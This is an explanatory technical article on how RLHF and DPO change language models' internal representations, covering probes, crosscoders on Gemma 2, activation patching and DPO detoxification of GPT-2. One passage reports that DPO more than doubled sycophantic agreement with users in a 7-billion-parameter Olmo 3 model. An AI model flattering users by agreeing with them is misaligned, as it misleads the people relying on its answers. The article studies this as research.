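# How preference training changes a language model's internal representations and its abilities

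## How preference training works and where its effects can be looked for

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its developers first train it to predict ordinary text and then train it to act as an assistant. Preference training is part of the second stage. It uses judgements that one answer to a prompt is better than another to make answers of the better kind more probable. When people supply the judgements, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes RLHF as still the dominant method of fitting models to human wishes.

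Preference training makes a model more helpful and more likely to refuse requests, and sometimes worse at things it did well before. The change in its answers does not show whether training removed something from the network, added something, or only changed how the network uses what it already had.

### The usual order of training

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a shorter "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and a stage that lets the model handle longer texts. The result is the base model, which continues the text it is given. It may follow a question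 with an answer or with more questions, since both are plausible continuations.

Post-training then has three stages in the Instruct version of Olmo 3. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example answers to about 2.2 million prompts. The second is preference training, which uses about 260,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. A mathematics checker compares the result with a reference and returns 1 or 0, and a code checker runs tests. RLVR is not preference training, but the distinction is not always clear in practice. In the Think version of Olmo 3, which reasons at length before answering, about a fifth of the prompts in this last stage are general chat, and another language model grades the answers to them.

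A study's conclusions can depend heavily on which two checkpoints it compares. On PopQA, a test of little-known facts, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 16.5 after SFT, 20.7 after preference training and 14.1 after the final stage. A study that compared only the first and last of these scores might attribute the loss to preference training, even though the score rose during preference training and fell afterwards. The base model may also show some assistant-like behaviour before post-training, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining.

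Other developers order the stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the checkpoints of Apertus 1.5, another open model, as SFT, reinforcement learning, preference training and a final alignment stage. One branch of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement-learning stage combines RLHF with rewards for reasoning and for completing tasks. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, developers who train for reasoning or agent work often skip preference training. Those who do use it rarely run it only once, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as a continuing process in which preference data and reward models keep changing.

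### From paired judgements to a reward

The classic RLHF procedure starts from the SFT model. It produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. To turn such marks into something a model can maximise, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring the first answer depends on the difference:

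P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is one unit higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is three units higher has a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

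A second network, the reward model, learns to estimate r. It is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and its training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected pairs. The language model then trains by reinforcement learning to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that π produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for the answer to π_ref's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on, and because the language model could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The weight β sets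 the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are only two answers, with reference probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The first answer's weight becomes 0.6 × e² ≈ 4.43 and the second's stays at 0.4, so the first answer's probability is 4.43 / 4.83 ≈ 0.92. With β = 2, it would be only about 0.71.

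A one-unit lead in reward means that judges prefer the first answer 73% of the time, but the ideal model gives that answer 92% of the time. This increase can occur even when the optimisation works correctly, because β is small and the reference model already favoured the first answer.

Under the formula, an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, and one at a millionth, with the same one-unit lead over everything else, ends near seven millionths. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, show how much the starting probability matters in practice. They trained models to produce a particular film quotation and rewarded only the complete quotation. A model that began at 3.5% reached 99.9%, while one that began at 0.3% reached only 0.7%, because it almost never produced the quotation and so had almost nothing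 to learn from. Partial credit helped on one competition mathematics problem, where an all-or-nothing reward took a model from 3.9% to 10.2% correct and a reward for intermediate steps took it to 92.2%. Both tasks used checkable rewards rather than preferences, so they bear on RLHF only by analogy, but they are evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can only select among things a model already does often.

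### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

RLHF in this form needs an extra network and constant sampling during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes both by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can cheaply compute Z(x), since it runs over every possible answer. The Bradley-Terry model, however, uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is identical in both and cancels. Substituting what is left into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that involves only the model and its reference, with y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one:

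loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ] − β log[ π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ] )

The quantity inside σ is the preference margin. It measures how much more the chosen answer's log-probability has risen than the rejected one's, relative to the reference model, multiplied by β. The margin starts at zero. In the example above, the first answer's probability grows by a factor of 1.53 and the second's falls to 0.21 times its original value. The logarithms of these two factors differ by 2, and multiplying by β = 0.5 gives 1, which equals the reward gap in the example.

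Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, both probabilities can fall while the gap grows.

DPO and RLHF share this solution in theory, but they can still produce different models. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers that the language model generates during training. DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs, often written by other models. If every judgement of a pair favours the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. How far the model moves then depends on when training stops as well as on β, which may be one reason Ettinger and colleagues found early stopping important in preference training.

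### Who makes the judgements

This mathematics does not require a human judge. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same procedure, but a language model compares the answers. One variant, Constitutional AI, has a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. AI feedback is attractive because it costs less than human feedback, and open research has relied on it heavily.

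In the best-known case, *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions, drew four answers to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The version commonly used for DPO takes the answer with the highest overall score as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected (*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, 2025). A study that trains on these pairs is therefore a study of GPT-4's preferences, even if its title refers to human preferences. GPT-4's preferences only partly match human ones. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone picked the answer humans preferred 66.8% of the time, averaged over four datasets of human preferences, where guessing gives 50%. Some of the shortfall must come from disagreement between people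 and from the reward model's own errors.

In much of the Olmo 3 preference data, the chosen answer comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. No judge compares the two answers, because the larger model is assumed to answer better. GPT-4.1 judged the remaining pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to less sycophantic agreement with users than training it on the large-against-small pairs alone. The effect of DPO therefore always depends partly on which pairs are used.

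### Inside the network

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, processes text through a stack of layers. At every token position it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the step, in simplified form, as

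r_(ℓ+1)(t) = r_ℓ(t) + Attn_ℓ(r_ℓ)_t + MLP_ℓ( r_ℓ(t) )

where r now means the stream (not a reward), ℓ the layer and t the position. The attention part moves information from one position to another. The MLP part (a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. Because layers only add, what an early layer writes stays in the stream until a later one cancels it, so information can be present in the middle of the network and have no influence on the answer.

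A feature is a direction in this space of numbers that represents a recognisable property of the text, such as being in French or being insulting. Networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls superposition. A single neuron therefore seldom corresponds to a single property. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation.

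Circuits for different tasks are less separate than the term suggests. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and then disabled them. With one of their two extraction methods, disabling a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits of other tasks. Circuits made up of individual neurons were specific to their tasks but varied greatly from one example to the next. Researchers who find that preference training altered "the circuit for" an ability therefore need to check that the same components do not also serve other abilities.

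Preference training can change what layers write into the residual stream, how later layers use it, or the readout, which is the last step from representation to answer. Researchers have tools for studying each, from training simple classifiers on activations to swapping activations between models.

### Lost, unused or mis-scored

A model that passes a test before preference training and fails it afterwards may have lost the ability being tested. It may also still have the ability but not use it, or use it but give the answer in a form the test does not accept.

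The last possibility, that a score changed because of how the test was run or graded, is the easiest to check and the easiest to forget. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one unchanged model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 0.08% when answers were cut off at eight tokens and 93.18% when the limit was 1,024. Verma also graded the same set of answers with three different rules for finding the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a security model that scored 0.3% when its output had to match the expected answer exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

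Comparisons of models before and after preference training are especially prone to scoring errors, because the training changes style and length. Ettinger and colleagues observed that models often learn from preference pairs to write longer answers, which can be scored incorrectly. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the scoring program took the last option mentioned in a response, so a model that gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong lost the point. That error alone gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points over a wordier one. To check for such errors, researchers can read the answers, then retest the same model with a looser format and length limit to see whether its score recovers.

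If the answers really are wrong, the next step is to check whether the network still holds the information needed to get them right. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured this exactly by pretraining transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol could expand in six ways, then fine-tuning them on text that used only three. The share of the three deleted rules in the models' output soon fell from a half to nearly zero. Yet when the deleted rules appeared in the prompt, the models still interpreted them and predicted the continuation almost as well as is possible, and the internal vectors for deleted and kept versions of a symbol stayed nearly the same. Both signs of understanding faded only after orders of magnitude more training. This gap widens at lower learning rates, since halving the rate doubles the time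 until the behaviour stops and quadruples the time until the representation disappears. Luo and colleagues used SFT, so the timings may not carry over to preference training, but the same approach can be used to look for unused abilities. An unused ability can be detected when the model can interpret what it no longer produces, when a classifier can read the information from its activations, or when a different prompt or a small intervention inside the network brings the behaviour back.

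Often that is the intended result. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should not make them itself.

Erasure is the hardest of the three to establish, because the evidence for it consists of failures to find something. The evidence is stronger when classifiers find nothing, no prompt or intervention restores the behaviour, and retraining takes about as long as it would for a model that never had the ability. Even then, a better probe might find what earlier ones missed. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of private data in fine-tuned models, therefore calls information "hidden" when direct questions fail to recover it, and does not treat that failure as proof that the information was deleted or that it is still stored intact.

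## Comparing a model before and after training: the tools, and what they show in Gemma 2

Two checkpoints of one model have the same layers and process a prompt at the same token positions, so researchers can run both on identical text and compare their activations at each layer and position. Some tools for this measure whether the activations contain a piece of information, and others measure whether those activations affect the answer.

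### Probes

To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs the model on several hundred true and false statements, records the residual stream at one layer and position, and fits a logistic regression that separates the two groups. The probe's score on new statements measures how well a weighted sum of the activations distinguishes true statements from false ones.

*Represented but misread* takes several precautions against a probe succeeding for uninteresting reasons. It puts each group of related texts entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, so the probe can't succeed by recognising a topic. It also repeats the procedure with shuffled labels, where the probe should fail. Finally, it compares the probe with classifiers that see only word counts, letter sequences or surface statistics such as sentence length. If a classifier using only word counts does as well as the probe,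 the probe's success is weak evidence of what the network has computed.

The study scores probes and the models' own answers on the same scale:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The function z converts that chance into standard deviations. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, and an AUC of 0.76 gives a d′ of about 1. A negative d′ means negative examples tend to score higher than positive ones. If d′ is high for the probe but low for the answers, this suggests that the model represents something it does not use well.

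Probe transfer compares two checkpoints by fitting a probe on one and testing it on the other. The researcher first standardises each checkpoint's activations separately, so that only the probe's direction matters. The transfer deficit is the loss in d′, averaged over transfers both ways. If the deficit is large but each checkpoint's own probe works, training has moved the property to a different direction without removing it.

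Finding information with a probe does not establish that the model uses it, since the information may have no effect on later layers. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to choose a property in advance. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Because of superposition, the dictionary has many more entries than the vector has dimensions. To work out what an entry stands for, researchers read the texts on which it is most active. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), a comparison of six preference-training algorithms, uses probes to pick a layer and a sparse autoencoder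 to interpret the features there.

The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, and the missing part may affect the model's behaviour. The feature descriptions are also hypotheses that need testing on new texts.

Sparse autoencoders trained separately on two models produce two dictionaries of features that may not match. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to avoid this problem. It learns one dictionary for both models, and each feature has a single activation strength but two directions, one for each model. If a feature's direction has substantial length in only one model, the feature should be specific to that model. The Gemma comparison below shows that this inference can fail badly.

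### Patching and stitching

Activation patching tests whether differences between two models' activations cause differences in their answers. The researcher runs a donor model on a prompt and stores its residual stream at one layer. The researcher then runs the recipient model on the same prompt, overwrites its residual stream at that layer with the donor's at chosen positions, and lets the remaining layers run. If the recipient's answer moves towards the donor's, the overwritten activations carry part of the difference between the two models. Repeating the test at other layers and positions shows where in the network and the prompt that difference lies.

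One way to report the result is as a share of the original difference between donor and recipient. If the recipient has a d′ of 0.5, the donor 1.5 and the patched recipient 1.2, the patch transferred 70% of the difference. Shares below 0% or above 100% are possible because the patched recipient can behave unlike either original model.

Stitching exchanges activations at every position at once, so the lower layers of one checkpoint feed the upper layers of the other. Checkpoints that descend from the same base model usually need no translation, because their activations use nearly the same coordinates. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different families and had to train a linear map to carry activations from one to the other. Researchers can check a stitched model by measuring how well it still predicts ordinary text.

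*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post from the same team as the Gemma crosscoder study, describes a stitching experiment that replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model with those of the chat version, a few at a time. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid followed instructions but kept the base model's directness. When asked who had trained them, hybrids with fewer chat layers named ChatGPT and OpenAI. The hybrid correctly named Gemma and Google only once the replacement reached layers 20 to 25. The post suggests that the chat layers represented being a chatbot, and the remaining base layers turned this into the chatbot best known from their training text. The observation is informal, but it shows how old later layers can turn a new early computation into output that neither model would normally produce.

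The same dependence makes it hard to say where a change is. Suppose that swapping in the trained model's upper layers produces the new behaviour. Those layers may hold the whole change, or they may need input that only the trained model's lower layers supply. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, separates the two cases by running all four combinations of lower part U and upper part L, from the base model B and its trained descendant D. Y is the lead of the trained model's preferred token over the base model's, in logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities):

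Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

Δ_B is the effect of the new upper layers on the base model's activations, and Δ_D is their effect on the trained model's activations. If C is near zero, the new upper layers work equally well on either. A positive C means the new upper layers rely on changes in the lower layers.

In five pairs of base and instruction-trained models, the trained upper layers added 0.76 logits when run on the base model's activations and 2.44 when run on the trained model's own. Much of their effect therefore depended on the lower layers. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the effect depended little on the lower layers. On mathematics prompts, its upper layers added 3.43 logits on base activations and 3.28 on the fine-tuned model's own activations. A researcher who patched only within the trained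 model would see a change in the late layers in both cases.

The desired answers alone do not determine which pattern emerges. Zhou fine-tuned pairs of models on the same answers in several formats, requesting each format in ordinary words for one model and with a made-up code for the other. Training with the codes raised C by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, relative to training with ordinary instructions. A plausible reason is that the lower layers first had to learn what each code meant.

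Patching and stitching also both create a hybrid network that nobody trained, in which a layer may receive activations it would never normally receive. A change in the hybrid's output shows that the activations can have an effect, but does not prove that the intact model works the same way.

### A crosscoder for Gemma 2

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues applied a crosscoder to Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They took activations from layer 13 of 26 on 100 million tokens of web text and chat, and gave the crosscoder a dictionary of 73,728 features.

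For a text x, let h_base(x) and h_chat(x) be the two models' activations. The crosscoder computes one strength f_j(x) for each feature j from both of them, and sets it to zero if the result is negative. It then rebuilds each model's activations with that model's own directions d_j:

ĥ_base(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j,chat + b_chat

The terms b are constant offsets. Training reduces the gap between the rebuilt and the real activations while keeping few features active. The original crosscoder pursues the second aim with an L1 penalty, a cost proportional to

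Σ_j f_j(x) · ( ‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖ )

where ‖d‖ is the length, or norm, of a direction. To sort the features afterwards, researchers compare the two lengths:

Δ_norm(j) = ½ · ( 1 + ( ‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖ ) / max( ‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖ ) )

The value is 0.5 when the base and chat directions are equally long, 1 when the base direction has length zero, and 0 when the chat direction has length zero. Minder and colleagues count features from 0 to 0.1 as base-only, from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and from 0.9 to 1 as chat-only. The chat-only band is fairly loose, since it includes features whose base direction is up to a fifth as long as their chat direction.

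By this measure, the L1 crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features. Many of them had no discernible meaning, so the count alone doesn't show that chat training added thousands of new concepts to the model.

### How the L1 penalty invents chat-only features

Minder and colleagues trace the false features to two effects of the penalty. One, which they call *complete shrinkage*, can happen when a feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model. The penalty grows with the length of the feature's base direction, but including a weak feature improves the reconstruction only slightly. Training shrinks the base direction to zero if that reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The base model still has the feature, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

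The other effect, *latent decoupling*, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. For a feature with strength 2 and directions of length 1 in both models, a single shared entry has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A base-only entry and a chat-only entry with the same strength have a total penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 and give the same reconstruction. Splitting can even save a dictionary entry when both models represent a concept in the same way but each also uses it in some contexts where the other doesn't. An accurate dictionary needs three entries, for the shared, base-only and chat-only uses, but the L1 crosscoder can achieve the same loss with two, one for each model.

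To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed *latent scaling*. They take a feature's chat direction and find the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ_x ‖ β · f_j(x) · d_j,chat − h_base(x) ‖²

They do the same for the chat activations and compute ν = β_base / β_chat, which should be near 0 if the base model lacks the feature and near 1 if it has the feature as much as the chat model does. In a simple case where the feature always has the same strength when present, and the chat model has it whenever the crosscoder marks it as active, ν is the fraction of those times when the base model has it too. If the base model has a supposedly chat-only feature 70% of those times, ν would be 0.7.

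Two further ratios show whether the cause is shrinkage or decoupling. The first comes from fitting the direction to the base model's reconstruction error, which contains the missing information under shrinkage. The second comes from fitting the direction to the reconstruction itself, where other features represent that information under decoupling.

Of the 3,176 features, 2,132 had a ν above 0.6, and Minder and colleagues count these as falsely identified as chat-specific. That leaves 1,044, about a third. This threshold is lenient, because at a ν of 0.6 the base model still has more than half as much of the feature as the chat model. Most of the 3,176 features fail their stricter definition of chat-specific, which requires an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5.

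### What BatchTopK changes

BatchTopK replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. In each batch of texts, the crosscoder keeps only the strongest activations, here 100 per token on average, and sets the others to zero. A direction's length alone no longer adds to the loss, so training doesn't push useful directions to shrink. Splitting a shared feature now adds two active features toward the limit instead of one.

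| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only features | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared features | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only features | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only features with ν above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |

(The remaining features fall between the bands.)

BatchTopK gives a much shorter list of chat-only features than L1, but it does not find fewer real ones. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 features with the highest relative norm from each crosscoder, and the BatchTopK set contained more chat-specific features at every cut-off they tried. The pattern recurred in other models, where L1 crosscoders gave false positives for 49.5% of the supposedly new features in Llama 3.1 8B and for 58 of 59 in a model given extra reinforcement learning for reasoning.

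For the reasoning model, BatchTopK found no new features. This is weak evidence that the training added none, because BatchTopK crosscoders favour shared features. A shared feature that reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so the crosscoder selects it over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that this bias makes standard crosscoders consistently miss the features behind narrow fine-tuning, which are rare and contribute little to the total error. Preference training applied to an already fine-tuned model may well make similarly small changes.

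Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve part of the dictionary for each model instead. On artificial data with known answers, their version recovered more of the features unique to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it generally also produced more false ones.

### What the chat-only features respond to

The chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder are mostly easy to interpret. One is active when a user states something false. Another responds to questions about the model's own experiences, feelings and preferences. Its activation reached 57.1 on a user's question about when Gemma had been scared, but only 15.7 on a question about when people are scared. Others respond to jokes, requests for a summary or a rewrite, questions that leave out necessary information, and the length of answer the user wants.

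Several features related to refusal respond to different triggers. One reached an activation of 75.8 on a request for bomb-making instructions and stayed at zero on a hostile remark about French people. A second stayed at zero on the bomb request and reached 47.9 on the remark. A third responds to sensitive content in general, and a fourth becomes active only after the model has refused.

To test whether such features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added their directions to the chat model's activations as it processed a harmless question about making cheese. The bomb-related feature made the model decline to give instructions on the grounds that the process required special knowledge and safety precautions. The stereotype feature, at five times the strength, made it object to harmful stereotypes. Each feature therefore triggered a particular kind of refusal, but in both cases the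 model then went on to discuss cheese.

About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. These markers come between the question and the answer, so the model can gather information about the request there before it starts to write. An earlier crosscoder for the same two models was trained without Gemma's chat template, and only 265 of its 16,384 features were chat-only. The missing template may partly explain the small number, although that crosscoder also had far fewer features in total.

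### How much of the gap the features close

Minder and colleagues then measured how much these features contribute to the difference in behaviour. They started from the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat directions of a chosen set S of features, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers:

h_S(x) = h_base(x) + Σ_(j in S) f_j(x) · d_j,chat

They measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the intact chat model. The baseline was the divergence with no features added. The test used 512 chat exchanges with answers written by the chat model.

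Replacing the crosscoder's whole reconstruction of the base activations with its reconstruction of the chat activations closed 59% of the gap over full answers and 78% over the second through tenth tokens. The gap was more than three times as large over these early tokens, which often determine whether the answer helps or refuses. Both kinds of crosscoder did equally well on this test, so the L1 version captures the difference between the models but sorts it into the wrong features.

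How the features are sorted matters when only some of them are added. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norm from the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them in half. Adding the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the early gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, relative norm did not identify the more useful features, but latent scaling did. These results come from sets of about 1,600 features, so they don't show that the 134 strictly chat-only features could do the same alone.

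Template tokens had a large effect even though there are few of them. Using the chat model's activations on only those tokens, and the base model's on all others, worked as well as or slightly better than adding the more chat-specific half of the features.

Over full answers, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it captured. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports better results from a simpler method, a sparse autoencoder trained directly on the difference between the chat and base activations. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, against about 60% for the crosscoder. Every version of the test uses the chat model's upper layers, so the percentages cover only the difference that has built up by layer 13 and leave out whatever chat training changed in the upper half of the network.

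### New features or new uses

A chat-only feature may represent a concept the base model already had. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that now responds to different text. The L1 crosscoder's errors suggest that the second case is common. Its supposedly exclusive features included 109 pairs, each with one base-only and one chat-only feature, that pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mostly in different contexts, so the models seemed to represent the same concept in the same way but use it on different occasions. *SAE on activation differences*, a post describing another version of the simpler method, also calls the line between exclusive and shared features blurry.

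The numbers in the table support the same conclusion. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 134 features are chat-only and more than 62,000 are shared. This kind of crosscoder favours shared features, so the ratio probably understates how much changed, but it is still unlikely that training replaced the model's concepts wholesale. The evidence comes from the middle layer of a small model, and Minder and colleagues did not examine the shared features in detail.

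### Crediting a change to one stage

The Gemma comparison covers only the base model and the finished chat model. The chat model has been through both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training, so any new feature could come from either. SFT is a likely source of the features on template tokens, because a model usually meets the chat format there first. The refusal features are harder to assign, because a model can learn to refuse from example answers or from judgements that prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. The study is good evidence about chat training as a whole, but it cannot show what preference training contributed.

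Olmo 3 has checkpoints from each training stage, so researchers can compare the SFT and DPO checkpoints to see only what changed during DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* compared behaviour across checkpoints and found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through the final stage.

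Even then, the stages differ in more than their method. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, repeated the Olmo 3 stages with the published datasets. Its SFT run made two passes over the data at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵. Its DPO run made one pass over a different, much smaller dataset at 1 × 10⁻⁶, one-eightieth of the SFT rate, and with half the maximum text length. The final reinforcement-learning run used different data from both and lasted 450 steps.

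These settings could themselves produce a misleading result. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with artificial grammars, described above, a model trained at lower learning rates changed its behaviour long before its representations changed. If the same holds for preference training, DPO could appear to leave representations intact simply because developers use low learning rates and train briefly. A probe that transfers perfectly from the SFT to the DPO checkpoint would be equally consistent with this explanation and with the idea that learning from preferences is inherently shallow.

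The order of the stages matters too, since each starts from the model the previous one produced. Zhou measured the interaction C at three successive checkpoints of Tulu, another open model, and found 0.46 after SFT, 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 at the end. Zhou warns against crediting DPO with the increase of 1.27, because the checkpoints are cumulative and differ in data and objective as well as in stage. DPO applied directly to the base model might have had a quite different effect.

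Controlled training can answer questions that comparisons of released checkpoints leave open. *Represented but misread* fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model under five conditions that used the same 20,000 conversations and differed only in a small set of added examples. A similar test of preference training would train two copies of one SFT checkpoint with the same prompts, learning rate and number of steps. One copy would train with DPO on pairs of answers, and the other would learn to imitate only the chosen answers. If a feature appeared only in the DPO copy, and did so again when the experiment was repeated, that would be strong evidence for an effect of the preferences themselves.

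## Toxic language: what DPO changes inside the network

Toxic language is the most closely studied case of what DPO does inside a network. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, an old base model with 355 million parameters, to stop producing toxic language. They did no SFT first, so every difference between the original model and the trained one comes from preference training.

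### Keys, values and toxic directions

Each of GPT-2 medium's 24 MLP layers contains 4,096 neurons. Neuron i has two vectors, both as long as the residual stream. Its key k_i determines when the neuron is active, and its value v_i is what the neuron adds to the stream. For a residual stream x, the layer computes

m_i = GELU( x · k_i )

MLP(x) = Σ_i m_i v_i

The dot product x · k_i is large when x points in the direction of the key. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into negative numbers close to zero. The layer's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation m_i.

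The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final stream and that token's output embedding, e_w. If e_w · v_i is positive, a positive activation of neuron i makes token w more likely. Researchers can therefore see which words a neuron promotes by listing the tokens with the highest e_w · v_i.

To find the neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe, and many of these promoted swear words, insults or sexual terms.

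They tested the directions on 1,199 prompts known to draw extremely toxic text from language models. An automated scorer gave GPT-2's continuations an average toxicity of 0.453. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer's stream reduced this to 0.245, and subtracting a single value vector from layer 19 reduced it to 0.305. These directions can control toxicity, but the test doesn't show how much of the original toxicity came from the neurons, because the researchers chose how much of each vector to subtract.

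### The training pairs and the offset

Lee and colleagues built the preference pairs using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The chosen answer was GPT-2's own continuation, and the rejected answer was one GPT-2 produced while a method called PPLM pushed its activations towards the toxicity probe's direction. They made 24,576 pairs, and training converged after about 6,000. Average toxicity fell to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The original model continued the prompt "You are such a piece of" with an obscenity, while the trained model continued it with "work".

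The same probe direction helped create the rejected answers and identify the toxic neurons. This may make the effect of training look simpler than it would with human judgements, because people reject answers for many reasons.

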